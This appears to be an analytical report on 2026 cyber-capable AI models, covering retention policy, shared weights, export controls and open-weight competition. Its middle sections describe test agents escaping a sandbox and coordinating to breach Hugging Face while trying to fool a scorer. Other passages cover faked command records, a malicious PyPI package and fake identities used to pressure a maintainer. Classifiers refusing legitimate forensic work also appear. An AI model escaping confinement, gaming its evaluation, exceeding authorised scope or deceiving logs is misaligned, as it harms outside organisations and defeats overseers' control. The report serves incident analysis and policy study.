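Anthropic's 30-day storage rule covered all Fable and Mythos traffic, even for customers who used the models through another company's cloud. Until then, many business customers had relied on zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) illustrates attacks that span several conversations with an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated work to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but never explained why it had to be 30 days.

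Banks and other regulated companies accepted the security argument but still could not use the models, because they would have had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive data. Anthropic had warned that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic did not apply the 30-day rule to its latest Opus model.

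Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and began a public beta in November. Customers still keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Software scans these records for signs of an attack and alerts the customer and Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations, so the customer has to investigate.

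This should work well against an outsider with a stolen login, since the customer also wants to catch the intruder. It's a weaker check on the customer's own staff. If a dishonest employee handles the alerts, Anthropic will know that something happened but will have to ask the customer what it was. Anthropic's staff could not read the flagged transcripts themselves, as they did after the company's biological filters failed.

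TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system reached them. Anthropic also let eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention use Mythos 5.2 on the same terms. Some users of the least restricted version could therefore work without leaving a stored record, although records would be most useful for that version.

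### Shared weights or a separate variant

Unlike Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber have weights of their own.

Selling one model with and without safeguards **costs less** than building a separate variant. Anthropic trains one model and tests its abilities once, and vetted defenders benefit from every improvement to the public product. A separate variant needs further training, its own tests and its own copies on the servers, but the developer can add skills that the public model lacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

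A separate variant also lets the public model keep stricter refusals. With shared weights, any training that makes the model accept exploit work for approved defenders also makes the public version more willing to do it. The classifiers then have to stop requests that a stricter model would have refused. Anthropic's September card rates Mythos 5.1 as somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse. Fable 5.1 shares this greater willingness, which may be unrelated to defenders' needs.

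**Speed of correction** depends more on the classifiers than on the weights. In June, Anthropic had an improved classifier ready within three weeks and did not have to retrain Fable 5 or repeat the tests of its abilities. OpenAI can update the monitors around its separate variants in the same way. Either company would need much longer to correct a weakness in a model's own refusals, and OpenAI might have to do it twice because its variants are separate.

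A wrong setting does more damage when both versions share the same weights. If Anthropic's systems treat a Fable customer as a Mythos customer, that customer gets a model that writes working Firefox exploits in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the fallback model. The trained refusals remain, but Anthropic has loosened them to allow professional security work. If OpenAI's classifiers failed on the ordinary GPT-5.5, the customer would still face that model's stricter refusals.

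Separate weights do not prevent every such mistake. OpenAI's systems could send a request to the wrong model, and contractors got into Mythos Preview in April even though it had no public version. But a system with shared weights only has to omit a check for a customer to get the looser refusals, while a system with a separate variant has to send the request to a different model. Lifting safeguards subject by subject also gives Anthropic more combinations of settings to get right.

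**Theft** of Fable 5's weights would also give the thief Mythos 5, because the two models share the same weights. Anthropic conceded in its June system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think that such states were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

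A thief who copied the weights of OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 could train away its refusals and would then have roughly what GPT-5.5-Cyber offers. Giving the cyber variant separate weights therefore protects against theft only to the extent that the variant has skills the public model lacks. Separate weights do let the developer keep such a variant on fewer machines. Anthropic can't do this with Mythos 5, because the same weights have to be wherever it serves Fable 5, including on other companies' clouds.

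## July 2026: models tested without safeguards attack outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that models had attacked outside organisations during security tests, though nobody had told them to. The testers had switched off the classifiers to measure what the models could do. In April, Anthropic could end the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview by cutting off the people responsible, but the people running these tests were authorised.

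### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It began in an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, a model receives a program with a particular vulnerability and must write an exploit that retrieves secret data to prove the attack worked. In early July, OpenAI assigned these tasks to tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model.

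Two models took part in the attack. OpenAI attributes most of it to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had trained this model to persist with hard tasks and work with other agents. Only a few employees used the model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in a version with safeguards.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that both models had reduced refusals for the test and lacked the classifiers it puts around its products. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that neither was a helpful-only model, so both still had some safeguards.

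The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. They could install software through an internal service that many agents shared, and they misused this service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Agents in training started leaving each other messages through the service in May. By 26 May some had used it to get online, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service, and investigators then found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The incident response managers did not yet know how important the messages were.

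| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents get online again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
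| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about activity in its own research network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never went into use. Agents also used exposed logins for four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

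Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and used a Chinese open-weight model to help investigate. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was about agents that had taken control of machines in OpenAI's own research network. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

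OpenAI had trouble finding every copy of the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down and the models' weights were locked away. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version, which had been used little.

### What METR found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. The team examined more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

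The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret data for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

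OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, saying the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' transcripts, but the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. METR's account is more convincing because it draws on individual agents' reasoning, although an AI model sorted the motives and the researchers had no time to check its work carefully.

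The agents' reasoning also shows that many recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some gave up their chance of completing their own tasks so they could run experiments for the group.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked records, appearing to run one command while running another. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but it matters for any model version with reduced safeguards because logs are one of the few protections left.

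The attack had slowed before Hugging Face shut the agents out. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was, so luck may have limited the damage.

OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigation covered and could remove confidential details. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or security. Its researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts. They did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed.

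#### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI attributes the breach to a rare and unexpected combination of events, but concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The strongest evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack is the alert of 27 June, because staff identified the misuse of the service and let the test continue.

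### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Each model was asked to find a secret on a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left internet access on. The models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring, but kept their safety training.

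Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It noted in its reasoning that the company was real but continued, in some runs assuming the company was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

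Anthropic at first regarded these cases as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, which had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

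In the same work, Anthropic restarted the run in which the research model had stopped its attack. The model continued the attack most of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The two organisations it could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic had not noticed them until it searched for them.

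### The UK institute's test

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It tested seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 of the 122 runs included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

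In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 also sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

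iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that both actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, in which it used public internet services to connect attack tools it had set up. That leaves nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs with such actions, or about one in five, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs influenced each other. One Mythos 5 agent left login details and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

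AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute published its findings on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

It is hard to establish whether Mythos 5 knew that it was dealing with real people. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the model judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real" (GitHub hosted the project) but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI returned to the question on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, after replaying the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also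 said more often that they were being tested.

### What the missing safeguards would have done

The tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had several things in common besides the missing classifiers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Left open by mistake | Given on purpose |
| Problem with the task | Many tasks were probably impossible | Models could not reach some targets, and had no limits on where to look | Some instructions made the task seem impossible |
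| Cooperation between agents | About 1,200 on one message board | None | Some agents reused others' accounts |

The public safeguards would probably have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic checked its three main cases and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all of them, but it did not give a result for the fourth case. OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym. METR thought that classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

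These classifiers would also have stopped the tests, because ExploitGym consists of writing exploits, and a classifier that blocks exploits blocks the authorised work along with the break-in. Fable 5's classifiers had likewise flagged almost every attempt at ExploitBench. Classifiers can therefore protect the public version, but testers who need to measure a model's full abilities can't simply switch them back on, and neither can approved defenders whose job is to write exploits.

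Other safeguards could stay on during a test. In OpenAI's products, a second model can review risky actions before the first one carries them out. OpenAI applied this review to a set of runs from the breach and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. A similar system at Anthropic would have blocked two of Anthropic's three main cases. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in Codex, its programming product, could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the usual rate. OpenAI calls its results preliminary, and both companies were judging their own products. The agents in these runs were also not trying to get past a reviewer, but they might try if they knew about one.

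The evidence is weakest for AISI's test. Classifiers like Fable 5's would probably have interrupted the hacking exercise before Mythos 5 approached anyone. But a classifier trained to recognise hacking might let through a message urging a maintainer to accept a change, because the message contains no exploit.

OpenAI reports that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But people would still have had to act on the alert, and the June alert was not enough even though it reached the right people. Anthropic found that a monitor of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims about a simulation also misled the monitor.

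### Internet access

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its cases. Isolation would also have prevented AISI's, since Mythos 5 could not have contacted a maintainer without the internet. The evidence for isolation is stronger than the evidence for classifiers because it doesn't depend on predicting what a model or filter would have done. Restoring the public safeguards would have left the internet connection open, and a model that got past them could still have reached outside systems.

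OpenAI's case is harder because the company had already tried to isolate the agents. It cut their direct internet connection but left them access to a shared service that could reach the internet, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. A model that is good at finding flaws needs isolation that still holds after it has taken over one component. OpenAI adopted stricter isolation rules later in the year.

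AISI had reason to allow access because a test without it may underestimate what an attacker could do. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym includes 198 tasks, 22% of the total, that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that agents looked for other ways to succeed because they could not solve their tasks. An agent's chance of joining the board could also rise with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed it, and some agents were allowed far more than customers can buy.

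In AISI's tests, some agents attacked outside systems even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the attacks. Clearer rules might help with some models. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But the ExploitGym agents already had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability, and they put great effort into getting around those instructions.

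Public safeguards would have stopped the models from working on the task, but wouldn't have made it solvable. Customers can also unknowingly set impossible tasks, such as asking a model to break into a server that has no usable flaw. Anthropic's partners can give such tasks to Mythos 5, which they use without the cyber classifiers. Neither Anthropic nor AISI found signs of similar attacks in ordinary use, but a partner's penetration test is more like these tests than an ordinary chat is.

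### The models' own conduct

The models chose to attack outside systems, and that tendency is in their weights. Public products use the same weights, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and Mythos 5 shares its weights with the public Fable 5. Restoring the classifiers would have blocked many harmful actions but would not have changed how likely the models were to attempt them.

OpenAI traced part of this tendency to training. It reviewed past training runs and found that the model's attempts to cheat and to probe off-limits systems had become more common in runs that contributed to the research model. Some of this behaviour had earned a reward, which made the model more likely to repeat it. Anthropic looked for a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but did not find one.

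Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's honeypot test. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic's simulation can't establish what either model would do to a target it believed was real.

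## Summer 2026: the dispute over restricting defenders' tools

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team asked leading commercial AI models to help work out what the intruders had done. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, and the team finished the job with a Chinese model that anyone can download. Fortune (2026) reported that this drew more attention than the attack. Critics of the developers' restrictions have cited it since.

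### Hugging Face's log analysis

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team used AI agents to read all of the more than 17,000 logged events the intruders left behind, in order to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending a model large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the commercial safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

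The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

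In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, goes further. He argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, while attackers pick a model that doesn't refuse. He adds that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, and that most organisations could not have made it because they have no experience of running open-weight models. Hugging Face did not report how much time it lost.

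GLM-5.2 was a middling model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated its cyber abilities below those of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback model. GLM-5.2 was still good enough for Hugging Face, which needed a model that would read attack code.

Anthropic's July list classes log analysis and malware analysis as benign work that its classifiers should allow. Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused its requests, but if their developers have a similar policy, the refusals were filter errors rather than deliberate policy. The case is therefore good evidence that defenders need more accurate classifiers and a fast way to get approval in an emergency. It is much weaker evidence for giving more people access to a model like Mythos 5, because reading a log does not require writing exploits.

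### Who gains the ability to attack

The main argument for restriction is that a capable model gives people with little skill access to years of accumulated knowledge, whereas intelligence services already employ experts who can write exploits. Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and head of security at the security company Aisle, sets out this case in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* before arguing against it. She accepts that access controls can make attacks harder and reduce the number of attackers who can quickly use a new technique, even if they don't stop the most determined.

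Baloo objects that defenders need the same abilities, since they can't decide how urgently to fix a flaw without understanding how someone would attack it. She compares the restrictions to US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. Small companies and public bodies lose most, because they can't make up for a missing tool by hiring more people. She would ask whether a tool's total benefit to defenders outweighs its advantage to attackers, instead of whether it could help an attacker at all.

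That is a sensible test, but it doesn't always favour open access. A defender who has Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos 5 loses much of the ability to write exploits but keeps most of the ability to find flaws. The comparison with encryption is also imperfect, because encryption protects its user, while a model that writes exploits can be used to attack someone else.

Attackers often have easier methods than writing exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, 22% with stolen credentials and 16% with phishing. Restricting exploit-writing models would have done little to prevent the breaches that began with stolen credentials or phishing. But these figures date from when good exploits were expensive, and more breaches could begin with software vulnerabilities if exploits became cheap.

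Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI makes a different argument for restriction, based on speed. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had argued that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If he is right, giving both sides the same tool on the same day helps the attackers first. Baloo partly agrees. She thinks attackers currently have the momentum but expects defenders to gain more over five years.

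#### Stolen accounts and records

Cory Ondrejka, the chief technology officer of the military software company Onebrief, calls the problem "access asymmetry". He writes in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026) that attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while American defenders wait for authorisation, procurement and audits.

Supporters of restriction can correctly reply that a stolen account is better than a downloaded model, because the developer can close the account and read its records. But somebody has to notice the theft first. In April, Anthropic needed an outside tip to discover the contractors who were using Mythos Preview.

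Ondrejka concedes that the danger is real and that intruders would try to steal the access he wants to give defenders. He proposes verified and logged access for federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and contractors with security clearance, plus emergency approval during a major incident. Approved defenders could use a model's full abilities under their own organisation's security rules. Hugging Face, whose case he starts from, might not have belonged to any of these three groups, so emergency approval would have mattered most there.

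He would also measure how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool, and how often models refuse approved work. He writes that nobody tracks the waiting time today, so both sides are guessing how much restriction hinders defenders.

#### Commercial interests

Most participants in this dispute have a commercial stake in it. Ondrejka acknowledges that Onebrief has a commercial interest in the access rules and test facilities he recommends. Aisle uses both closed and open-weight models in its security work, so it benefits when both are easy to get. Cisco sells security products and has released its own open-weight models for finding flaws, but it also belongs to OpenAI's trusted access programme.

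Supporters of restriction have interests too. Anthropic competes with open-weight models, and its head of international business, Guillaume Princen, said they carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, IBM engineer Jeff Crume calls safeguards a losing battle that is still worth fighting. IBM is a member of Project Glasswing and already has access to Anthropic's restricted models.

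### The June memorandum

The US government took both sides of the dispute within a week. On 5 June, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It gives military and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that new models from several suppliers reach staff quickly. It also gives officials 90 days to plan computing facilities and a range for testing AI systems, although the range depends on money from Congress.

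The memorandum covers people who work in national security. Ondrejka praises its aim but thinks the government has not yet solved the problem, because the memorandum gave no access to a private company under attack.

One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government wants to prevent suppliers from switching off a tool during a war, but the clause could also make a version with reduced safeguards harder to control. Cutting off access is the developer's best defence against a stolen login. If the developer gives up that power, the agency has to detect the intruder and respond by itself.

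### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

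According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is the right one to make, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks only what weaker models already do freely.

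#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds for the order. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department applied that regulation to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

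It was also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights.

The government's best reply is that foreign developers could use their access for distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the same rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though experts can reverse engineer it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

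#### The terms of return

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign staff of both the partners and Anthropic. For a few days, selected US organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, while Fable 5, which had more cyber safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. Officials evidently considered knowing who the users were a more reliable safeguard than the classifiers.

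The same day, OpenAI released its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6.

The department withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer.

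Anthropic announced four commitments along with the return. It would give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion.

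The episode showed defenders that a hosted model can become unavailable overnight for reasons unrelated to them. This is why Baloo warns security chiefs about relying on a few AI providers. Nobody could have withdrawn a copy of GLM-5.2 already running on a company's own servers.

### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who can download an equally good model does not need to break into a closed one. Open-weight models also have weak safeguards. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, refused none of the offensive tasks set by the testing company Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Anthropic's tests, it refused openly harmful requests but accepted 64% of them when they came with a misleading cover story, as Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports.

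Several organisations have estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the closed models that score about as well as the best open-weight one and comparing release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, later did the same for GLM-5.3, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

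| Estimate | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on network attacks |
| NIST, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, late 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The independent estimates of the lead for late 2026 therefore run from about four to seven months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February estimate, made before Mythos Preview, that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lead means tasks 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lead means tasks 2.8 times as long.

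#### Exploits, long attacks and simple flaws

A single score can't show how much a model's ability varies between skills. In July, Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it could not take full control through any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. The leading US models, with their outer safeguards off, did so through 20 on average.

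By September, Anthropic had reported that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai was delaying the release of the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. If the weights came out on schedule, anyone could download a model that wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, less than five months after Anthropic had judged that model too dangerous to release.

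Closed models had improved by then, and their lead is clearer in long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all 12 in similar but not identical tests. The evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference in two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek open-weight model 73%. In the harder network, they scored 27 and 21 out of 31. The DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3 per attempt and the OpenAI model $17 to $46, so an attacker could run the weaker model many more times for the same money.

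There may be no gap for simple flaws in websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications built for the test, more than any of the closed models. The test did not include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's most permissive ones. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real networks.

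#### Does the gap make guarding pointless?

Restricting access to a closed model does little to keep attackers from skills that open-weight models already have. Blocking a public model from finding ordinary web flaws now mostly inconveniences honest users. Restriction still helps with the hardest exploits and long attacks on networks, because attackers can't get those capabilities from a model they can download.

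It may also help preserve the lead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on exploits because its developer, Moonshot AI, had trained it on Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's classifiers had removed the exploits. This is plausible but unproven, since it assumes that Moonshot copied Claude, as a US official alleged. GLM-5.3's results soon afterwards suggest that any such effect doesn't last long.

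A weight leak would be more serious. If someone published the weights of Mythos 5.2, the lead over open-weight models would vanish that day for every skill. A thief gains less from stealing a model as the gap shrinks, but a lead of four to seven months is still worth protecting.

### How long a delay is worth its cost

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, doubts that the delay achieved much (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3, which was about as capable, had been available for over a month when he wrote, and he saw little sign of disaster.

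A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert stood by most of his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

His comparison leaves out what defenders did during the almost five months they had with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights were due. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox. A quiet September could equally mean that the delay was unnecessary or that it worked.

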